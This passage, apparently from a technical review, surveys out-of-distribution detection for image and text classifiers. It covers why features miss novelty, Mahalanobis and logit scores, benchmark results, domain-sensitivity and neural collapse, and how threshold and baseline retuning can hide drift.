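where the matrix V and the vector a are fixed for that region. The gap between the largest logit and the others then grows in proportion to α, and the largest probability approaches 1. If the gap between two classes grows by 1 for each unit of α, the odds at α = 10 are already about 22,000 to one. The theorem holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have identical rows in V. Dividing the logits by a constant, as ODIN does, only means that the input must go further out to reach the same probability.

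In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples. The bumps fade to zero far from all the examples, so the probabilities approach 1/K. The Mahalanobis distance should also catch most of the inputs in the ReLU theorem, because their features usually grow with α and move away from every class centre.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so nobody can scale a photograph without limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images, though they add that the same idea can in principle still produce high-confidence images. The theorem does not explain why a classifier would accept an ordinary photograph of an unfamiliar object.

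### Features that training did not need

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to recognise only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of its test images correctly. When they then gave it images of dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Fur or four legs would be enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, so a feature that distinguished cats from dogs would not have reduced the training error.

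To measure how common this is, they took two ResNets and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, all trained on ImageNet. The novel images came from ImageNet-OOD, the textures and iNaturalist. For each network and collection, they trained a linear classifier to tell the features of normal images from those of novel ones, and tested it on held-out images. They call this classifier the Oracle, since a real detector would have no novel examples to learn from. They attribute any confusion that remains, measured as one minus the Oracle's AUROC, to indistinguishable features.

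The Mahalanobis distance does worse than the Oracle, and much of the gap comes from features irrelevant to the novelty. For example, suppose 100 independent features each have a standard deviation of 1, and novel inputs differ from normal ones only by a shift of 3 in one feature. The Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 0.97 using that feature alone, but about 0.67 using all 100, because random variation in the other 99 hides most of the difference.

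Li and colleagues estimated the size of this effect with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They applied it to the normal and novel features together, then recalculated the Mahalanobis distance using only the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best result. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the Oracle. But the useful directions depended on the novel images. With the smaller vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD images but worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs.

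A more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, so the Oracle is not a strict upper limit. In practice the gain seems small. When Lee and Kang (2026) fitted similar classifiers to the features of 11 ImageNet networks in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, replacing a linear classifier with a small neural network raised the average AUROC only from 0.989 to 0.991.

Their main result concerns what such a classifier learns. They compared a linear classifier tested on new images from the same foreign dataset with one that had trained only on other foreign datasets:

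| Normal data | Same foreign dataset in training | Only other foreign datasets in training | No foreign data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

The last column gives the AUROC of a score that Lee and Kang built from the Mahalanobis distances alone. On CIFAR-100, training on the wrong foreign images gave worse results than using none. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from recognising a particular collection of images, which may differ from the normal data in ways that have little to do with new classes. So although the error that Li and colleagues attribute to irrelevant features is real, a developer could not remove much of it without knowing which novel images to expect. They may also have underestimated the error from indistinguishable features, if the Oracle recognised some novel images by the style of their collection.

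Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in other networks, including text classifiers. In 19 settings, a linear classifier with access to novel examples reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only on normal data matched it. The gap was widest for a text classifier trained without messages from a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, where the normal-data detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the linear classifier scored 0.88. For some classes of scanned documents, the gap was only about five points.

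Balachandran also traced one failure to a faulty test. A detector that measured how a document classifier responded to having parts of its network switched off had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, far below chance. The memos were supposed to be novel, but both the classifier and the detector had been trained on them. After Balachandran removed them and retrained, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A surprisingly bad result on near OOD data can therefore come from a flawed benchmark.

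### Uncertain about normal inputs, confident about novel ones

Scores based on logits also miss whatever the features leave out, because the classifier calculates its logits from the features. Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small early neural network, to distinguish cars from trucks and then tested it on pictures of dogs. It labelled many clear pictures as trucks, with nearly the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks.

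A larger test covered 14 ImageNet models and used the same three collections of novel images. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and over 60% for energy and two other logit scores. These averages hide failures on particular kinds of image, such as the striped patterns in the texture collection, where all the logit scores performed about as well as guessing.

A classifier can also have good reason to be uncertain about normal images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mug, but the dataset gives each photograph one label. A good classifier should divide its probability among the classes present. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and tried to distinguish them from ImageNet-OOD images, but obtained an AUROC of only about 0.6. Lowering the threshold to catch more novel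 images would also flag many of these ordinary photographs.

One example from language uses BART, a language model fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. BART correctly classified 96.3% of normal test pairs, which came from a dataset covering many genres. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal pairs, detectors using logit scores accepted 95% to 96% of pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, and 83% to 88% of pairs from QNLI, a dataset based on questions about Wikipedia. Accepting the SNLI pairs is not necessarily a failure, because SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels and BART may answer many of its pairs correctly. Whether a detector should flag them depends on its purpose.

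Combining a feature-based score with a logit-based one might help if the two failed on different inputs. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis score and the maximum softmax probability on a common scale and added them. For some models, the sum did better than either score alone on textures, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, an established method that also combines features and logits, was no more consistent. Neither combination can detect a difference between inputs that the features don't capture.

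### Better scores and larger pretraining

One could reply to this criticism that good scores on good networks do much better. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested 44 ImageNet models on five collections of novel images. The average FPR@95 was 52.7% for the maximum softmax probability, 53.0% for energy and 42.5% for the usual Mahalanobis distance. Dividing each feature vector by its length before computing the Mahalanobis distance reduced the last figure to 34.9%.

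The modified distance works because normal data don't fit an assumption behind the usual Mahalanobis distance. If the features of each class followed a bell curve, as that distance assumes, the lengths of the feature vectors would vary little in a space of about a thousand dimensions. In several networks they varied widely, both within and between classes, and inputs with short feature vectors received low distances whether they were normal or not. Images of a single colour tend to produce weak activations and therefore short vectors, so a detector could miss even a plain black square. With a network called SwinV2, the usual distance failed on 10 of 17 simple artificial patterns, while the modified distance failed on none.

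This partly answers Li and colleagues. Length was a misleading attribute, and a developer could discover without any novel data that it violated the model's assumptions. But a developer cannot tell in general from normal data which violations matter. A worse fit to the normal features improved detection in Li and colleagues' experiment with the identity matrix, while a better fit improved it in Müller and Hein's experiment.

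Pretraining on more data has a larger effect. ImageNet-21K is a bigger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. The following figures are for the modified Mahalanobis distance, averaged over the same five collections:

| Network | FPR@95, trained on ImageNet only | FPR@95, pretrained on ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 44.6% | 24.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 36.2% | 18.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 40.1% | 26.7% |
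| DeiT3-B | 46.7% | 32.5% |

The best of the 44 models, EVA02-L, reached 17.7%. A network trained to distinguish thousands of additional classes probably has features that help with unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues agree that extensive pretraining is useful, and found that, across 54 models, more accurate classifiers were generally better at detection.

The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, and models pretrained on ImageNet-21K showed a sudden jump in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, with almost no change in their accuracy on normal images. The ImageNet-OOD images fall outside the final classifier's thousand classes, but the network has already learned features for them. The jump is encouraging for a developer whose unusual inputs resemble something in the pretraining data, but it is weak evidence about inputs that resemble nothing there.

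Increasing model size alone reduced errors slowly. The largest model Li and colleagues tested was the biggest DINOv2, a vision transformer with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 142 million unlabeled images. With this model's features, the Oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5%, and the best ordinary detector did worse. Maximum softmax probability had an FPR@95 of 56.2%.

### The state of the benchmarks in 2026

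Results in 2026 vary widely with the choice of novel images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested EVA02-L with 21 detectors and reported the best result for each collection. FPR@95 was 1.2% on iNaturalist plants, 16.9% on NINCO, a collection checked by hand to remove normal classes, and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. The ImageNet-OOD figure is probably too low, because EVA02-L had been fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K. On the paper's own new collection, FPR@95 was 65.0%.

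That collection consists of mistakes in ImageNet itself. Another team rechecked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the thousand classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two annotators examine each of these, with a third joining to settle disagreements, and kept the 655 that clearly showed something from outside the classes. One is a Denison barb, a small striped fish, which ImageNet labels an electric ray. The best result for any supervised model was 64.4%, from a version of DINOv3 with 6.7 billion parameters.

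These images are hard partly because they went through the same collection process as the normal images, so a detector cannot exploit differences between sources. Lee and Kang showed that detectors' use of such differences is a problem in other tests. The images are also hard because they were selected from those that had already fooled people, so 65% is not an estimate of how often a detector would miss novel images in ordinary use.

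Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried vision-language models, which measure how well an image matches text. Their detector compared each image with the names of the thousand normal classes and a list of other names, and flagged the image if too much of the total similarity fell on the other names. The best of these models, SigLIP2-g, had an FPR@95 of 71.8% without the list of other names. This fell to 51.3% with a list of about 19,600 names that a language model had generated as closely related to the normal classes, and to 6.0% with the correct names of the 655 novel objects.

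This result supports one part of Li and colleagues' argument and weakens another. SigLIP2-g's features can distinguish nearly all of these difficult objects, so indistinguishable features are no longer the main obstacle for the best models. But the detector gets the full improvement only when it is given the correct names, which describe the novel inputs themselves. A list of likely relatives recovers less than a third of the improvement.

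The best score also depends on the network, how it was trained, and how far the inputs are from the training data. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on networks trained in several ways. On convolutional networks, energy and the largest logit did best for near OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive for distant ones. Other scores did best on fine-tuned vision transformers. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet, and no detector was best for all of them.

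Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used this dependence to choose detectors without novel data. They measured how tightly the training features clustered and how well they aligned with the classifier's weights, then used one type of convolutional network to learn which detection scores suited which measurements. On another type, the best score on their shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the ideal choice than the best fixed score did. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned vision transformers, their shortlist did only about as well as a random one of the same size.

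### Detecting errors instead of novelty

Another reply is that developers usually care about novelty only because it leads to mistakes. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) propose in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should predict the mistakes directly. The model's scope is the set of inputs x for which the classifier's answer, f(x), equals the correct answer, Ω(x), and the monitor should flag everything outside it. The scope depends on the model, so the monitor should flag fewer of the same inputs when the classifier is better.

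This definition avoids some awkward decisions about what counts as OOD. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 93.7% of the original images. As they brightened the images in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. There is no obvious step at which the images leave the distribution, but we can still check whether the classifier got each one right.

Guérin and colleagues then asked how many errors a perfect novelty detector would catch. They combined 27 sets of novel or altered images with two networks. When the images showed new classes, the detector's median recall for errors was below 0.93, because the classifiers also made mistakes on normal images. Recall was even lower for changed conditions and for images deliberately altered to cause errors. With changed conditions, the detector also rejected many correct answers.

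The share of errors that a perfect novelty detector catches depends on how common novel inputs are. If a share π of inputs belongs to new classes, on which every answer is wrong, and the classifier is wrong on a share e of normal inputs, the detector's recall for errors is

π / [π + (1 − π)e]

With e = 6.3%, the CIFAR-10 classifier's value, recall is 94% when half the inputs are novel but only 14% when 1% are. When novel inputs are rare, most errors occur on ordinary inputs, so a novelty detector is a poor substitute for an error detector. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns vision systems for landing aircraft, likewise describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for errors.

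The two goals can also favour different methods. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, the rankings for novelty and for errors differed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability scores best identified misclassified normal images, while other scores did better on novel ones. The choice of goal also affects how a monitor is trained. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that training data usually include examples that the classifier gets wrong, which are in-distribution but outside the model's scope. Guérin and colleagues removed these examples before fitting a monitor that draws a box around the normal features. Its average recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision.

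Using the detector to catch the classifier's errors answers Li and colleagues' criticism for familiar classes. Uncertainty about the label is a sensible warning of a mistake, so flagging a photograph with several objects may be useful. Accepting an SNLI pair is not a failure if BART answers it correctly. Li and colleagues recommend deciding whether a system should detect changed conditions or cope with them, since designers build classifiers to ignore many such changes.

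The criticism holds for new classes. Any answer the classifier gives for an input from a new class is an error, so a monitor can catch the error only by detecting that the input is new, and it has the same features to work with. A developer can use labelled normal data to measure how well a monitor catches ordinary mistakes, but not how well it catches mistakes on new classes, because the data contain none. In the example of cars and trucks, the dogs had nearly the same confidence scores as the trucks, so a threshold that accepted 95% of the trucks would also accept about 95% of the dogs.

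## Why can refining a model or its detector make it less sensitive to novelty?

A classifier's features leave out differences between inputs that were not needed for its training task. Further training can remove more of these differences, including some that a detector relied on. It can also shrink the disagreement within an ensemble, which other detectors use as a sign of novelty. Developers can also weaken the detector directly, by raising its threshold to reduce false alarms or by refitting it to recent traffic. Accuracy and the false positive rate, which developers can measure on normal data, may stay the same or improve in all these cases.

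### Domain-sensitivity collapse

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers trained on images from a single visual domain, such as microscope images of colon tissue. Every class shares the properties that distinguish these images from other pictures, so those properties don't help the classifier tell one tissue type from another. Representing them wouldn't lower the training loss, and it would require weights that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pushes toward zero.

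A linear model shows how training can reduce sensitivity to novelty. Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let each input be x = ya + s, where a is the direction in which the classes differ and s is variation unrelated to class. The model computes features z = Ax, and training penalises large entries in A. Any part of A that responds to directions other than a adds to the penalty without improving classification, so the best A responds only to a. If a novel input differs from a normal one by a shift δ at right angles to a, then Aδ = 0 and the two inputs have identical features.

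For real networks, Yang, Kar and colleagues split the covariance matrix of the normal features into two parts:

Σ = Σ_between + Σ_within

Σ_between measures how far apart the class centres are, and Σ_within measures how much features vary around them. The C class centres can differ from their overall mean in at most C − 1 directions, which span the class subspace. If training shrinks Σ_within towards zero, nearly all the variation lies in this subspace, however many features the network has.

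Effective rank measures how many directions the features use. If λ̂_i is the share of the total variance in direction i, then

r_eff = exp(−Σ λ̂_i log λ̂_i)

Variance spread equally over ten directions gives an effective rank of 10. Two directions with 90% and 10% of the variance give about 1.4.

The experiments used ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, and eight datasets: colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, yoga poses, waste and rocks. Yang, Kar and colleagues held out about a third of the classes in each dataset as near OOD data. In six datasets, the effective rank after training was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes. Colon tissue, for example, had six classes and an effective rank of 5.2. The effective rank was much higher for waste (79.0 for six classes) and rocks (307.9 for five) because images within each class varied widely. Yang,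 Kar and colleagues call the loss of the other directions domain-sensitivity collapse.

### What the collapse does to scores

One common detector scores an input by its distance to the k-th nearest training example in feature space (kNN). By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two feature vectors is the squared distance inside the class subspace plus the squared distance outside it. If normal and novel features both have an average squared length of at most τ² outside the subspace, the second part averages at most 4τ². From this, Yang, Kar and colleagues derive the bound

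W₁(S_ID, S_OOD) ≤ L(ε + 4τ²), with L ≤ 1

W₁ is the average amount the scores of normal inputs would have to move to match those of novel inputs, and ε is the difference that remains inside the class subspace. If both ε and τ are small, normal and novel inputs get similar distances.

The bound is too strict as written, and it is only a rough guide to detection. Suppose the normal features fill the class subspace densely, and the novel features are identical except for a displacement of 0.1 outside it. Normal inputs score about 0 and novel ones 0.1, but the bound allows a difference of only 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. The first step of the proof supports a term proportional to τ, not τ². More importantly, a threshold of 0.05 would separate these two groups perfectly, because a small gap is enough for detection if normal scores vary even less.

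This may be why some scores detect novelty better than others after the collapse. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, so it magnifies small displacements in directions where normal features hardly vary. In practice, developers add a constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable, which limits the magnification. Energy and the maximum softmax probability depend on the logits, and the classifier's weights lie almost entirely in the class subspace, so anything outside that subspace has little effect on these scores.

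Yang, Kar and colleagues tested the scores on far OOD images, including digits, textures, scenes and chest X-rays. They used the other version of FPR@95, which is the share of normal images flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD images. Random guessing gives 95%. The average was 25.6% for the Mahalanobis distance, 35.0% for kNN and 52.7% for energy.

### Fine-tuning a broadly trained model

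A developer might hope to avoid the problem by starting with a network that has seen many domains. Yang, Kar and colleagues tested this with the smallest version of DINOv2. They compared its original features with its features after fine-tuning on each of the eight datasets, using the Mahalanobis distance both times:

| Novel images | Normal images flagged at 95% recall, original features | After fine-tuning |
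|---|---|---|
| Other domains | 1.1% | 22.3% |
| Unseen classes from the same domain | 81.2% | 68.3% |

Fine-tuning made the features much worse for detecting images from other domains and somewhat better for detecting new classes. Their effective rank fell during training, while false alarms tended to rise. The effect varied between datasets. The false-alarm rate for other domains rose from 0.7% to 37.3% when the normal data were food photographs and from 7.2% to 59.8% when they were rocks, but it fell slightly, from 0.35% to 0.06%, when they were colon tissue.

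The original features were hardly better than guessing on unseen classes. For colon tissue, catching 95% of images from the held-out tissue types also meant flagging every normal image. DINOv2 represents all of these images as tissue under a microscope, with relatively small differences between tissue types. So neither set of features is more sensitive to novelty in general.

### Restoring the lost directions

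Yang, Kar and colleagues propose teacher-guided training, which combines the two kinds of sensitivity in one network. The original DINOv2 acts as a fixed teacher, and the classifier in training is the student. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the teacher's features u(x) for the training images, and the average for each class.
2. Remove the directions in which the class averages differ. The remainder, u_dom(x), contains the teacher's information about style, texture and other variation within classes.
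3. Train the student to classify as usual, and also to predict u_dom(x) from its own features z through a small additional network h. The combined loss is L = L_classification + λ E[1 − cos(h(z), u_dom(x))], where λ sets the weight of the second task.
4. Discard the teacher and h after training, so the final classifier costs no more to run.

With ResNet-50 as the student, the Mahalanobis distance flagged fewer normal images at 95% recall. The average share flagged fell from 25.6% to 13.9% in tests on other domains and from 70.1% to 59.1% in tests on unseen classes. Averaging the results that Yang, Kar and colleagues list for the individual datasets gives smaller improvements, from 22.5% to 15.6% and from 68.4% to 63.2%. Accuracy rose on five datasets, barely changed on two and fell by 4.1 percentage points on yoga poses.

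The individual results also allow a test of the explanation:

| Normal data | Training classes | Effective rank, ordinary → guided | Normal images flagged at 95% recall on other domains, ordinary → guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 → 12.1 | 12.7% → 0.7% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 → 9.9 | 3.7% → 0.9% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 → 15.9 | 13.7% → 1.8% |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 → 18.0 | 6.3% → 2.7% |
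| Food | 67 | 65.3 → 117.1 | 52.2% → 35.2% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 → 47.0 | 30.2% → 31.7% |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 → 64.9 | 14.5% → 17.9% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 → 389.3 | 46.5% → 33.9% |

In six datasets the effective rank rose and false alarms fell, and in the waste dataset the rank fell and false alarms rose, as the explanation predicts. The exception was yoga poses, where a tenfold rise in effective rank brought no improvement. Comparisons between datasets support the explanation less well. Rocks had by far the highest effective rank but nearly the worst detection, while kidney tissue had severe collapse but the best detection. The rock classifier had only 1,245 training images and an accuracy of 67%, so other problems may have hidden any benefit of its high rank. Effective rank is evidently not a reliable measure of how well a detector will work, because it measures how many directions normal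 features use, not whether novel inputs differ in those directions.

Guided training helped much less when the student was also DINOv2, reducing the Mahalanobis figure only from 22.3% to 21.5%. Yang, Kar and colleagues suggest that the student gained little because it was so similar to its teacher. Some scores also got worse, including the energy score, whose false alarms on other domains rose from 15.8% to 53.7% with clothing as the normal data. The method needs no examples of novel inputs, but it relies on more than the system's own data because the teacher was trained on a far broader collection.

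### Training without labels

If classification discards whatever the labels do not need, training without labels might seem safer. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that it has a blind spot too. Suppose an input has two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and the network trains on a task y₁ that depends only on x₁. The task might be to recognise two altered copies of the same picture. Let I(a; b) be the mutual information between a and b, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The theorem assumes that the network's representation z contains everything needed for the task and minimises

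L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y₁)

The first term penalizes all information z keeps about the input, the second rewards information about the task, and β sets the balance between them. Keeping information about x₂ would raise the first term without improving the second, so the best representation has I(x₂; z) = 0.

Now suppose the classes depend only on x₂, and the developer trains on some classes and leaves out others. Choosing inputs by x₂ does not change the distribution of x₁, because the two are independent. The representation therefore contains nothing about the classes, and no detector built on it can tell an unseen class from a familiar one. Yang, Yu and Desell call this label blindness. In their example, a network trained on photographs of faces could match altered copies by recognising the person and ignoring the expression. A detector using its features would then miss a new expression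 on a familiar face.

The same argument applies to training with labels. If y₁ is the class label and x₂ is the visual domain, the theorem describes domain-sensitivity collapse. In both cases the network discards information its task does not need.

Exact independence is rare in real data, and real networks do not compress perfectly. Yang, Yu and Desell use Fano's inequality to extend the argument to representations that keep a little information about the classes. If there are seven equally likely expressions and the representation keeps no information about them, any guess based on it is wrong at least six times in seven. If it keeps one bit, the guess is still wrong at least 34% of the time.

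To test for label blindness, they designed the adjacent OOD benchmark. They randomly choose 25% of a dataset's classes as novel, train on the remaining 75%, and repeat this with three different splits. As in Rozumnyi and colleagues' test, the normal and novel images come from one collection. The results below are AUROCs on seven facial expressions, 196 models of car and 101 kinds of food:

| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
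|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels, softmax baseline | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR (matches altered copies), Mahalanobis distance | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Network that predicts an image's rotation, Mahalanobis distance | 0.466 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| Diffusion model that fills in hidden parts, perceptual error | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN (compares images with text), best variant for each dataset | 0.587 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

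The three methods trained only on images did close to chance on faces and cars. CLIPN did well on cars and food, apparently because many captions in its pretraining data mention car makes and kinds of food. It did poorly on facial expressions. Emotion words in the captions often describe something other than a face, such as an angry fist.

The classifier trained with labels did better, but its FPR@95 was still between 81% and 89%, compared with 95% for guessing. The test also favours this classifier, because the novel classes differ from the familiar ones in the same kind of way that the familiar ones differ from each other. Labels for expression would help much less in detecting an unfamiliar camera.

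Label-free methods worked well in other tests. SimCLR did fairly well when Yang, Yu and Desell held out classes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose classes look more distinct, and did well on far OOD images. Yang, Yu and Desell consider such methods acceptable where adjacent novelty is unlikely, as with a collection of Second World War aircraft, which will gain no new types.

### The dispute over neural collapse

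Neural collapse is an extreme form of the clustering described above. Papyan and colleagues reported it in 2020 in classifiers that had continued training after they stopped making errors on the training data. The features of each class shrink towards a single point, and the class centres become vectors of equal length separated by equal angles, 120° with three classes and about 96° with ten. The weights of the final layer line up with these centres, and the classifier in effect chooses the class with the nearest centre.

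Several studies link this structure to better detection. In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the average feature vector of novel images became more nearly perpendicular to the normal class centres as training continued. Their score is the share of an input's feature length that lies in the main directions of the normal data. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2023) found that normal features move towards the final layer's weight vectors and away from the origin more than novel features do. A score based on both tendencies detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.944 after only 50 passes through CIFAR-10, against 0.913 for the softmax baseline.

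Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared layers within the same network. They trained three kinds of network on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. They added a projector, whose fixed weights encourage collapse, to the main part of each network, the encoder. The table gives the variation within classes relative to the distance between them, so a lower number means stronger collapse. FPR@95 is calculated using the energy score and averaged over eight collections of novel images.

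| Network | Variation within classes, encoder → projector | FPR@95, encoder → projector |
|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 2.18 → 0.39 | 87.6% → 65.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.76 → 0.34 | 86.2% → 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.77 → 2.75 | 90.9% → 83.2% |

Within each network, the more collapsed layer detected novel images better. The encoder's features were more useful for learning new classes, so Harun and colleagues recommend using a different layer for each task.

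Their other results weaken the evidence for a connection between collapse and detection. An ordinary VGG17 had more collapse than the modified network's encoder (0.77 against 2.18) but a worse FPR@95 (94.9% against 87.6%). A projector with one layer instead of two had slightly more collapse than the standard version, yet its FPR@95 was 87.4%. The modified ViT-Tiny had less collapse than an ordinary one and detected novel images better. Even the best model in the table misses most novel images, so these experiments do not show that collapse is sufficient for good detection.

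Evidence for harm comes mainly from the single-domain experiments, in which guided training usually raised the effective rank and improved detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested the effect more directly on CIFAR-10 by adding CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls features towards their class centres. Accuracy improved, but the average AUROC on three kinds of novel image fell from 0.948 to 0.937. The difference and the study are both small, and the detector had also trained on house-number images from the same collection as one of the tests. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* also found collapsed features in networks trained with logits of a fixed length, and improved detection by adding a loss term based on feature distances.

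| Study | Layer | Normal data | Comparison | Stronger collapse went with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harun and colleagues | Encoder and projector | 100 varied classes | Layers within a network | Better detection |
| Ben Ammar and colleagues | Last hidden layer | 10 varied classes | Stages of training | Clearer separation in direction |
| Yang, Kar and colleagues | Last hidden layer | Eight single domains | Ordinary and guided training | Usually worse detection |
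| Ray | A middle and a late layer together | 10 varied classes | With and without CenterLoss | Slightly worse detection |

Part of the disagreement is about what collapses. In *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022) scaled every feature vector to the same length during training and found both earlier collapse and better detection. Harun and colleagues cite this work as evidence that collapse helps, while Yang, Kar and colleagues cite it as evidence of harm. A follow-up by Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, suggests how both groups could be partly right.

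With this scaling, the loss depends only on a feature vector's direction, so each training step pushes the vector at right angles to itself. This makes the unscaled vector slightly longer, just as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than either of its other sides. Training therefore gives long vectors to inputs whose features it has adjusted a lot, while unfamiliar inputs tend to have shorter ones. The directions can collapse into tight clusters while the lengths still vary with familiarity. In ordinary training, neural collapse also makes the lengths more alike. Using length alone as the score, a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.974 on house numbers and 0.887 on CIFAR-100.

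The choice of data probably explains more. Tighter clusters of normal features help detection if novel inputs land between the clusters and hurt it if they land inside. In the worked example with means of 0 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, the AUROC is 0.92. If training halves both standard deviations without changing the means, the AUROC rises to 0.998. If it also reduces the distance between the means to 0.5, the AUROC falls to 0.76. The normal scores are equally tight in both cases, so a developer who measures collapse on normal data cannot tell whether detection has improved or worsened.

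A model trained on varied classes such as birds, trucks and ships needs many kinds of feature, some of which are likely to respond to a novel object, while a model trained on six types of colon tissue needs far fewer. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that many methods inspired by neural collapse rely on the strong assumption that normal and novel features point in different directions. This assumption is more plausible for varied data, but normal data alone cannot confirm it.

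### Raising the threshold

After retraining a model, a developer has to recalibrate the detector because the old threshold doesn't fit the new features. A fresh calibration set restores the chosen false positive rate even if the model has become less sensitive to novelty. The developer may also choose a lower rate, especially if reviewers complain about false alarms. The following table uses the earlier worked example with means of 0 and 2. The last column assumes 100 novel inputs for every 100,000 normal ones.

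| False positive rate | Threshold | Recall | Share of flagged inputs that are novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 1% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 12% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 4% | 30% |

Lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% removes 900 false alarms per 100,000 normal inputs, but also reduces the number of novel inputs caught from 37 to 14. The AUROC stays at 0.92 because it does not depend on the threshold.

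This can still be a sensible choice if reviewers have time for only 100 alarms. But reviewers examine only flagged inputs, so they may notice that a larger share of these deserve attention without noticing that the detector misses more inputs. Developers can also reduce false alarms by adding harmless but unusual inputs to the detector's normal data, as Feng and colleagues did with benign conversations in Swahili.

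### Retuning on recent traffic

Normal traffic changes, so many operators regularly recalculate what counts as normal. If they use recent unlabelled traffic, a harmful change can enter the baseline along with the harmless ones.

Suppose the average score in the worked example rises by 0.01 a day for 200 days, from 0 to 2, because of a gradual change the operator would want to know about. A detector that keeps its original threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of inputs at the start and 37% at the end. Now suppose the operator resets the threshold each day so that it would flag 1% of the previous 30 days' inputs. The current average is only about 0.16 above the 30-day average, so the detector flags about 1.5% of inputs on the last day. The alarm rate looks normal throughout, although the traffic has changed as much as in the first case.

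Public health provides a documented example of a moving baseline. The Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) includes three methods for detecting disease outbreaks from counts of cases. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* gives their formulas. The simplest, C1, compares today's count Y(t) with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the previous seven days, and raises an alarm if

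[Y(t) − μ] / σ > 3

If cases rise steadily by b a day, today's count is 4b above the mean of the previous seven days, and the standard deviation of those seven days is 2.16b. Today's count is therefore 4b / 2.16b = 1.85 standard deviations above the mean, whatever the value of b. Apart from random variation, C1 never raises an alarm for a linear rise, because the rise increases both the baseline and its standard deviation. An outbreak that grows by a constant percentage must grow by about 40% a day to raise an alarm.

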